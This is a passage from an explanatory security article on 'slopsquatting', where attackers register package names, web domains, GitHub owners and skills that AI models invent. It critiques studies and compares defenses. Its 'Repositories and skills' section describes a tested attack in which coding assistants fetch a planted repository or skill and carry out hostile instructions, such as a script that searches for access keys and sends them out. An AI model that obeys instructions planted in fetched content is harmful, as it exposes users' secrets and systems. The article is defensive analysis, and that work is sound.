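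| European bank | 35 days after | The domain had belonged to someone before |
| Sports betting company | 40 days after | The same person registered this and the next domain within 18 minutes |
| Another sports betting company | 45 days after | See above |
| National postal service | 51 days after | The site offered a malicious Android app |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before | The model cannot have given the attacker the idea in this study |

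In most of these cases a model produced the domain before an attacker registered it, but the dates alone can't establish Unit 42's conclusion that attackers are actively exploiting the models' inventions. Several of the domains combine a brand name with a word such as "login" or "business", and people who build fake sites have long chosen such names without help from a model. A model that has learned how companies name their websites will tend to produce the same combinations.

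The marketplace case looks stronger because the recovered logs show that an AI coding assistant helped the attacker copy the real shop and write the fake site's software. Unit 42 infers that the attacker also got the domain from a model, but describes no log entry in which an assistant suggested it.

Unit 42 treats the Emirati bank's domain as confirmation, since the attacker and the model arrived at the same name independently. But that is equally good evidence that attackers can find these names by themselves. The team also argues that the models could not have learned the malicious domains during training, because both models came out before anyone registered them. That order can't be true for the Emirati domain, which the attacker registered on 1 April 2025, about two months before the second model's release.

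A comparison group would help here too. Unit 42 watched so many domains that some matches would occur by chance. It does not report what share of the watched domains attackers registered, or how often they registered similar brand domains that the models had not produced.

The study also doesn't identify any victims who reached the fake sites through a model. People could have reached them through emails, text messages or advertisements, as in ordinary phishing. The overlap is still dangerous because if an attacker owns a domain that a model tends to produce, the model may send users there, however the attacker chose the name. Unit 42 found that 13,229 of the URLs, or 0.61%, were already on lists of malicious sites. Those sites are a risk to anyone who follows a model's links, but they may not have started as invented names.

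The headline estimate of about 250,000 unregistered domains is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's own breakdown of the 809,455 URLs that led nowhere:

| Where the invented part lies | Share | Could an outsider register it? |
|---|---|---|
| A page on a domain that exists | 49.7% | No |
| A subdomain of a domain that exists | 39.5% | No, because the domain's owner controls its subdomains |
| The domain itself | 10.8%, or about 87,630 URLs | Yes |

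Each URL belongs to one registrable domain, so 87,630 URLs can yield at most 87,630 unregistered domains. The real number should be lower because several URLs can share a domain, and the models produced 13 different URLs for the fake marketplace alone. The total could reach 250,000 only if many URLs in the subdomain row had unregistered parent domains, which contradicts Unit 42's definition of that category. Until the team explains the difference, 87,630 is the safer upper limit.

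### Repositories and skills

A model can also send a user to the wrong place even when the thing the user wants exists. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting attack "HalluSquatting". A GitHub address contains the names of the owner and the repository, but users often give an assistant only the repository's name, so the assistant has to supply the owner. If it guesses an account name that nobody has taken, an attacker could register that account and put a repository there. The repository could contain instructions that the assistant would follow as if they came from its user.

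The researchers asked six models for commands to download 15 repositories, 100 times per model and repository. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for the ten popular repositories created in 2025, and in 0.9% of answers for the five created between 2013 and 2018. The researchers attribute the gap to training data, since models can hardly know the owner of a repository that appeared after their training ended. Differences in popularity probably contribute too, since each of the older repositories had more than 180,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000.

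Attackers can't exploit every wrong owner name. Many of the wrong answers named accounts that already belonged to someone else, and some contained only a placeholder. An outsider could have registered the address in about 27% of the answers on recent repositories.

The results also depended heavily on web search. In one set of tests, the coding assistant Cursor CLI got 93.4% of addresses right when it searched the web first and 0.9% when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address. Measurements of models without search are therefore of little use for judging a particular product unless one also knows how often it searches.

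Spira and colleagues then tested the whole attack on six coding assistants, using a single recent repository. They registered an address that models often gave for it and put a harmless copy of the real project there. According to their ethics statement, they added the hostile instructions only to copies on their own test machines. They counted an attack as successful if the assistant fetched the copy and then carried out the instructions, for example by running a script. Success ranged from 20% to 65% across the combinations of assistant, model and type of attack. They ran each combination only 20 times, so these rates are imprecise. For example, 4 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 42%. The rates could also be quite different for other repositories.

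For general-purpose assistants, the researchers studied skills from ClawHub, a public catalogue for the assistant OpenClaw and related products. ClawHub gives each skill a display name and a separate identifier, and assistants often derived the wrong identifier from the display name. In tests of 14 skills with one model, 127 of 140 requests led to an unregistered identifier. This rate can't be generalized to the whole catalogue because the researchers chose skills whose names seemed likely to cause the error.

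The full attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of cases for these assistants. The researchers calculated these figures by multiplying how often the assistant installed the planted skill by how often an installed skill achieved its purpose, with each rate measured over 10 runs. Even 10 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate of about 72%.

These experiments demonstrate every step from invention to harm, but the researchers acted as both attacker and victim, as Lanyado did in 2023. ClawHub told them that it scans uploaded skills and blocks malicious ones. A real attacker would have to get past that check, but the researchers never submitted their hostile version to it. They expect that attackers could get through, and cite another investigation that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

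## How to choose defenses, and where each one fails

An existence check blocks an invented name only until someone registers it. Many other defenses share this weakness because they also rely on the registry to identify genuine packages. Suppose a model invents a package called `<name>`, and an attacker registers it on 1 March. The table shows which checks would stop a user from installing it.

| Check | 28 February | 2 March | 1 September |
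|---|---|---|---|
| The package exists | Stops it | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| The package is at least 30 days old | Stops it | Stops it | Lets it through |
| The package has at least 1,000 downloads | Stops it | Probably stops it | May let it through |
| The package is on the company's approved list | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, unless a reviewer approved it by mistake |

An attacker can pass the age check by waiting. Download counts are also weak evidence, since Lanyado's empty package was downloaded more than 30,000 times and attackers can download their own packages. The approved list is the strongest of these defenses because it records a person's decision about the package, and an attacker can't change that decision by registering a name.

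### Changing what the model writes

Fixing the model is appealing because it doesn't matter who owns a name the model never writes. But most methods only make invented names less common.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to reduce invented package names. Retrieval looks up relevant packages and adds their descriptions to the prompt. In self-refinement, the model checks its own answer and tries again. Fine-tuning trains the model further on answers without invented names. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the results. Retrieval cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented names from 16.14% to 12.24%, and self-refinement barely changed CodeLlama's, from 26.28% to 25.51%. Fine-tuning lowered the rates much further, to 2.66% for DeepSeek-Coder and 10.27% for CodeLlama, but it made both models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, DeepSeek-Coder's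 success rate fell from 72.6% to 45.7% and CodeLlama's from 18.3% to 4.3%.

Djire and colleagues compared seven methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. The table shows what share of package mentions were invented across the eight small models they tested.

| Method | What it does | Python | Ruby |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Picks tokens partly at random | 24.7% | 38.2% |
| Retrieval | Adds registry information to the prompt | 11.5% | 11.7% |
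| Self-refinement | Has the model revise its list up to five times | 19.0% | 31.9% |
| Greedy decoding | Always picks the likeliest token | 19.3% | 30.3% |
| Nudging | Lets another model choose where the first is unsure | 21.3% | 38.0% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favors tokens that a stronger model prefers more than a weaker one | 26.7% | 40.9% |
| ALCD | Applies DoLa only at selected tokens | 27.6% | 39.3% |
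| DoLa | Favors tokens that the model's later layers prefer more than its earlier ones | 32.3% | 46.6% |

Retrieval did best on average, but for JavaScript it raised the rate in seven of the eight models, and the average increase across all eight was 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect that their npm index or its settings caused the increase. Anyone who adds retrieval should therefore measure the rate for each language before and after.

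Greedy decoding is the easiest method to apply, since it only requires setting the temperature to zero. But without randomness, the same question nearly always gets the same answer, so an attacker can very easily find and rely on any invented name that remains. These rates don't measure that drawback.

A lower rate can also mean that the model is recommending fewer packages overall. When Liu and colleagues combined retrieval with self-refinement on CodeLlama, the rate fell from 6.27% to 1.30%, but the number of recommended packages also fell, from 1,004 to 231.

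These methods are less effective when the prompt already contains the invented name, for example because an agent read it in a README or a skill file. Djire and colleagues tested this with prompts that told the models to install nonexistent packages. Mistral-7b had done best with ordinary prompts, with a rate of 7.6% to 24.9% depending on the language, but its rate rose to between 46.6% and 76.6% with these prompts. Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language, but that rate was often still above 40%.

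PackMonitor is a stricter defense. When a model starts writing a package name after `pip install`, PackMonitor allows only tokens that can still lead to a name on a given list, and sets the probability of all others to zero. The name can end only when it matches a complete entry. Liu and colleagues used the 706,618 names then on PyPI as their list. The rate of invented names fell to zero in all five models they tested, but answers took 7% to 28% longer.

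The zero follows from the design as long as the list is correct, so the experiment mainly shows that the method is fast enough to use. A model that was about to invent a name must now finish with a real one, which could be abandoned, irrelevant or malicious. HumanEval scores stayed the same, but those tasks require code, not install commands, so PackMonitor would rarely have intervened. The tests covered only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not configuration files or coding agents. Because the method changes token probabilities, only whoever runs the model can add it.

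Two other methods change the model's weights while trying to avoid the damage that fine-tuning caused. One is adaptive unlearning, from *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026). The model answers programming questions, and a program marks each package name as real or invented. Training makes the invented names less likely and the real ones more likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. The program keeps varying the questions to find new mistakes. Adaptive unlearning cut the rate of invented names by 88% on question variations the model hadn't seen in training, without hurting its results on coding benchmarks.

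In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe BOUND, a method that locates the five parts of the network that most influence whether it favors invented names, and trains a small add-on for those parts. They tested it on questions that had drawn invented names in more than half of a model's answers. When the models listed packages, the share of invented ones fell from 44.2% to 15.3%, a relative reduction of 65.4%. The relative reduction was 34.0% for install commands and only 12.8% for packages imported in generated code. Because BOUND trains on package lists, the 65.4% reduction is weak evidence of how much it would help a coding agent.

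### When the registry is misleading

Most of these methods use the registry to tell real packages from invented ones, so a malicious registration can corrupt them. Retrieval may find the attacker's package and add its description to the prompt. PackMonitor will allow the name once someone updates its list, and its developers recommend regular updates so that users can get new packages.

Adaptive unlearning could do even more harm, because training would make the model more likely to suggest the malicious name. As Churilov notes, the *LLM Ghostbusters* paper warns of this and calls it "oracle poisoning". Malicious registrations can also make a model look safer than it is if a researcher counts every name now in the registry as real.

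Churilov found that strangers registered about 1% of invented names within six months, which suggests that few training labels would be wrong today. More could be wrong if attackers concentrated on the most frequent names, but he found no sign of this. People registered names shared by all five models at about the same rate as the others.

The best defense is to check when a package was first released. BOUND counts a package as real only if it had a release before the model's training data ended, so a name that an attacker registers after seeing the model invent it fails the test. The test also rejects genuine packages first released after that date. PackMonitor could get similar protection by using an approved list instead of a copy of the whole registry.

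### Controlling what gets installed

A company can enforce an approved list by running a private registry that contains only approved packages and blocking access to the public one. Trying to install an invented name then causes an error, whether a person or a program ran the command. If the install tool can fall back on the public registry, the company loses this protection and may also be exposed to dependency confusion. Someone also has to review requests for new packages, and if reviews take too long, people will look for ways around the system.

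Pinned versions help with packages a project already uses. A lockfile records the exact version of each package and usually a fingerprint of its files, so later installations fetch the same code. It doesn't help when an agent adds a package for the first time, because the package manager records the new package in the lockfile. A sensible rule is to let agents install from the lockfile freely but require approval to change it.

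A waiting period for new packages works only if someone detects the malware before the period ends. It should cover both the package's first release and the version being installed. If it covers only the first release, an attacker could publish a harmless package, wait, and then add malware in an update.

Blocking install scripts is only a partial defense, because a package's code also runs when a program loads it.

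An isolated environment can limit the damage from a bad installation, but it doesn't prevent one. In one of the attacks that Spira and colleagues tested, a script searched the whole computer for files containing access keys and sent them to a server. In a container with no real keys and no access to unapproved servers, the script would have found nothing to steal and could not have reached its server. But isolation during development offers no protection if the company later ships the malicious package in its product.

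Human approval is a weak defense when the request shows only the command, because an invented name looks plausible and is easy to approve without checking. The Softjourn engineer in Churchill's account stopped because of the source repository's age. An approval request should therefore show the package's age, its owner and a link to its source. People are also more likely to read the request if they are asked only about new packages instead of every command. Approval also depends on an assistant's default settings. Spira and colleagues report that one assistant, Cline, ran Python scripts without asking.

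Coding agents can also look up packages themselves, as the ones Trend Micro examined do, but a lookup that checks only whether a package exists will accept one that an attacker has registered.

### Detecting suspicious packages

Some detectors try to close this gap by examining a package's registry record. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* adds a classifier to an existence check. It flagged 179 of 823 package references, and half of the flagged names were already on PyPI. The researchers conclude that an existence check alone would miss half of the problem.

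In the researchers' breakdown, 36 of the 90 flags on existing packages were for "pil", and PIL is the module name of the real package Pillow. Another 18 were for names such as "faiss" and "skimage", which are also module names of real packages. These names are correct in an import statement, so many of the flags are probably false alarms, but in an install command they would fetch the wrong package. The researchers did not check which of the flagged packages were harmful.

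The classifier relies mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub, and a simple rule using those two facts alone worked equally well. But PyPI's public data rarely shows maintainers even for real projects, and anyone can add a GitHub link. The researchers didn't test the classifier against faked records. In their tests, asking a larger model from the same family was also a poor backup. It fixed only 14 of 85 failures, and often failed on the rest because it invented the same names.

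Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, treat such signs more cautiously. Their detector gives a recently registered package a risk score of 0.25 to 0.40 if it has only one release, no named author or almost no description. They set these scores by judgment, not from data on malicious packages. In 1,734 code samples, these rules raised ten flags, all for two real packages that the researchers do not call malicious. Given such weak evidence, they reasonably suggest having a person review packages that score above 0.20 and blocking only those above 0.90.

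### What registries can do

Registries can stop an outsider from claiming a name. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team the names that all five of his models had invented, the team found that its rules already blocked many of them. PyPI prohibits certain names and treats some spelling variants, such as a hyphen in place of an underscore, as the same name. That left 41 names registrable, a little over a third of those he sent. This figure applies to an early version of his list, and he has not updated the count. The security company Socket reviewed the 18 npm names and judged 12 registrable. Four of the others began with "@ember/", a scope (an owner's prefix) that belongs to the Ember project, so nobody else can publish under it.

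Many of the invented .NET and Go package names that Lanyado found were useless to attackers because they were tied to an owner. This defense works only if the owner in the invented name already exists. If the model invents the owner too, an attacker may be able to register that account, as Spira and colleagues did on GitHub.

Blocking only the registrable names that all five of Churilov's models invented would remove a large part of the risk he measured, because those names recur so often. Blocking is also better than defensive registration, in which a researcher or company publishes a harmless package to keep attackers out. Trying to install a blocked name still produces an error, so the user learns that something is wrong. With a defensive registration, the installation succeeds, existence checks pass, and safety depends on the owner keeping control of the account.

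Registries should also block new registrations of a package name after removing malware published under it. The models Churilov tested suggested 13 npm names that had previously hosted malware. npm had replaced those packages with its own placeholders, so users who install them no longer get the malware.

Registries can use their logs of failed requests to choose which names to block, and they should keep those logs private. They also need a confidential way to receive lists of names from researchers. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and that npm's support site sent him to a bug-bounty program unsuited to his findings.

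### Repositories, skills and domains

For repositories, the most useful defense is to look up the address before fetching anything. Cursor CLI usually got the address right when it searched the web, but Spira and colleagues found that whether it searched depended on the model and the user's wording. With Gemini 3 Flash, it searched in 99% of runs when told to clone a repository, and 12% of the addresses were wrong. When asked to write out the command instead, it searched in 2% of runs, and 98% of the addresses were wrong. The tool that fetches repositories should therefore always do the lookup, however the user phrases the request.

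Search isn't always enough. For one repository with an ambiguous name, Gemini searched every time and still gave a wrong address in 55% of runs. On ClawHub, assistants that were unsure of a skill's identifier installed the top search result, and an attacker can write a listing designed to rank first. For three skills with Chinese documentation, the correct entry didn't appear in the top ten results for an English request. An assistant that finds no exact match should show the user the candidates and their owners and let the user choose.

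For web domains, a company can ask models for its own addresses, register the most likely invented ones and put the rest on a watchlist. In the cases Unit 42 described where a model invented a domain before anyone registered it, registration came at least three weeks later, so a company that checks early has time to act. A watchlist lets the company warn customers and request removal sooner, but it doesn't prevent registration.

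### What to do first

Individual developers should start by finding an unfamiliar package through the official website or documentation of the product it is meant for, instead of copying the name from a model. This takes a minute or two and works even after an attacker has registered the name. A lockfile and a waiting period come next, and they need little attention once set up. Trying new packages in a container comes last because it only limits the damage.

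A company that runs coding agents should begin with a private registry of approved packages, enforced outside the agent so that it can't install other packages even if its instructions fail. Second, the company should keep passwords and access keys out of the agent's environment and restrict its network access, since human reviewers will sometimes approve a bad package. Third, it should require human approval for new packages, and risk scores can help the reviewers.

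For a model provider, the first priority is to build package lookups into its coding tools that report a package's age and ownership as well as whether it exists. Lookups also cover packages newer than the model's training data. The next priority is to train the model to invent fewer names, using only packages that existed before a fixed date as examples of real ones. Training takes longer, but it also helps people who use the model without those tools.

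A registry should first block the names that several models invent and that its logs show people requesting. This protects everyone who installs from it, even those who have never heard of slopsquatting. It should then scan new packages whose names had many failed requests before registration, because an attacker who claims one of those names is most likely to reach a victim soon.
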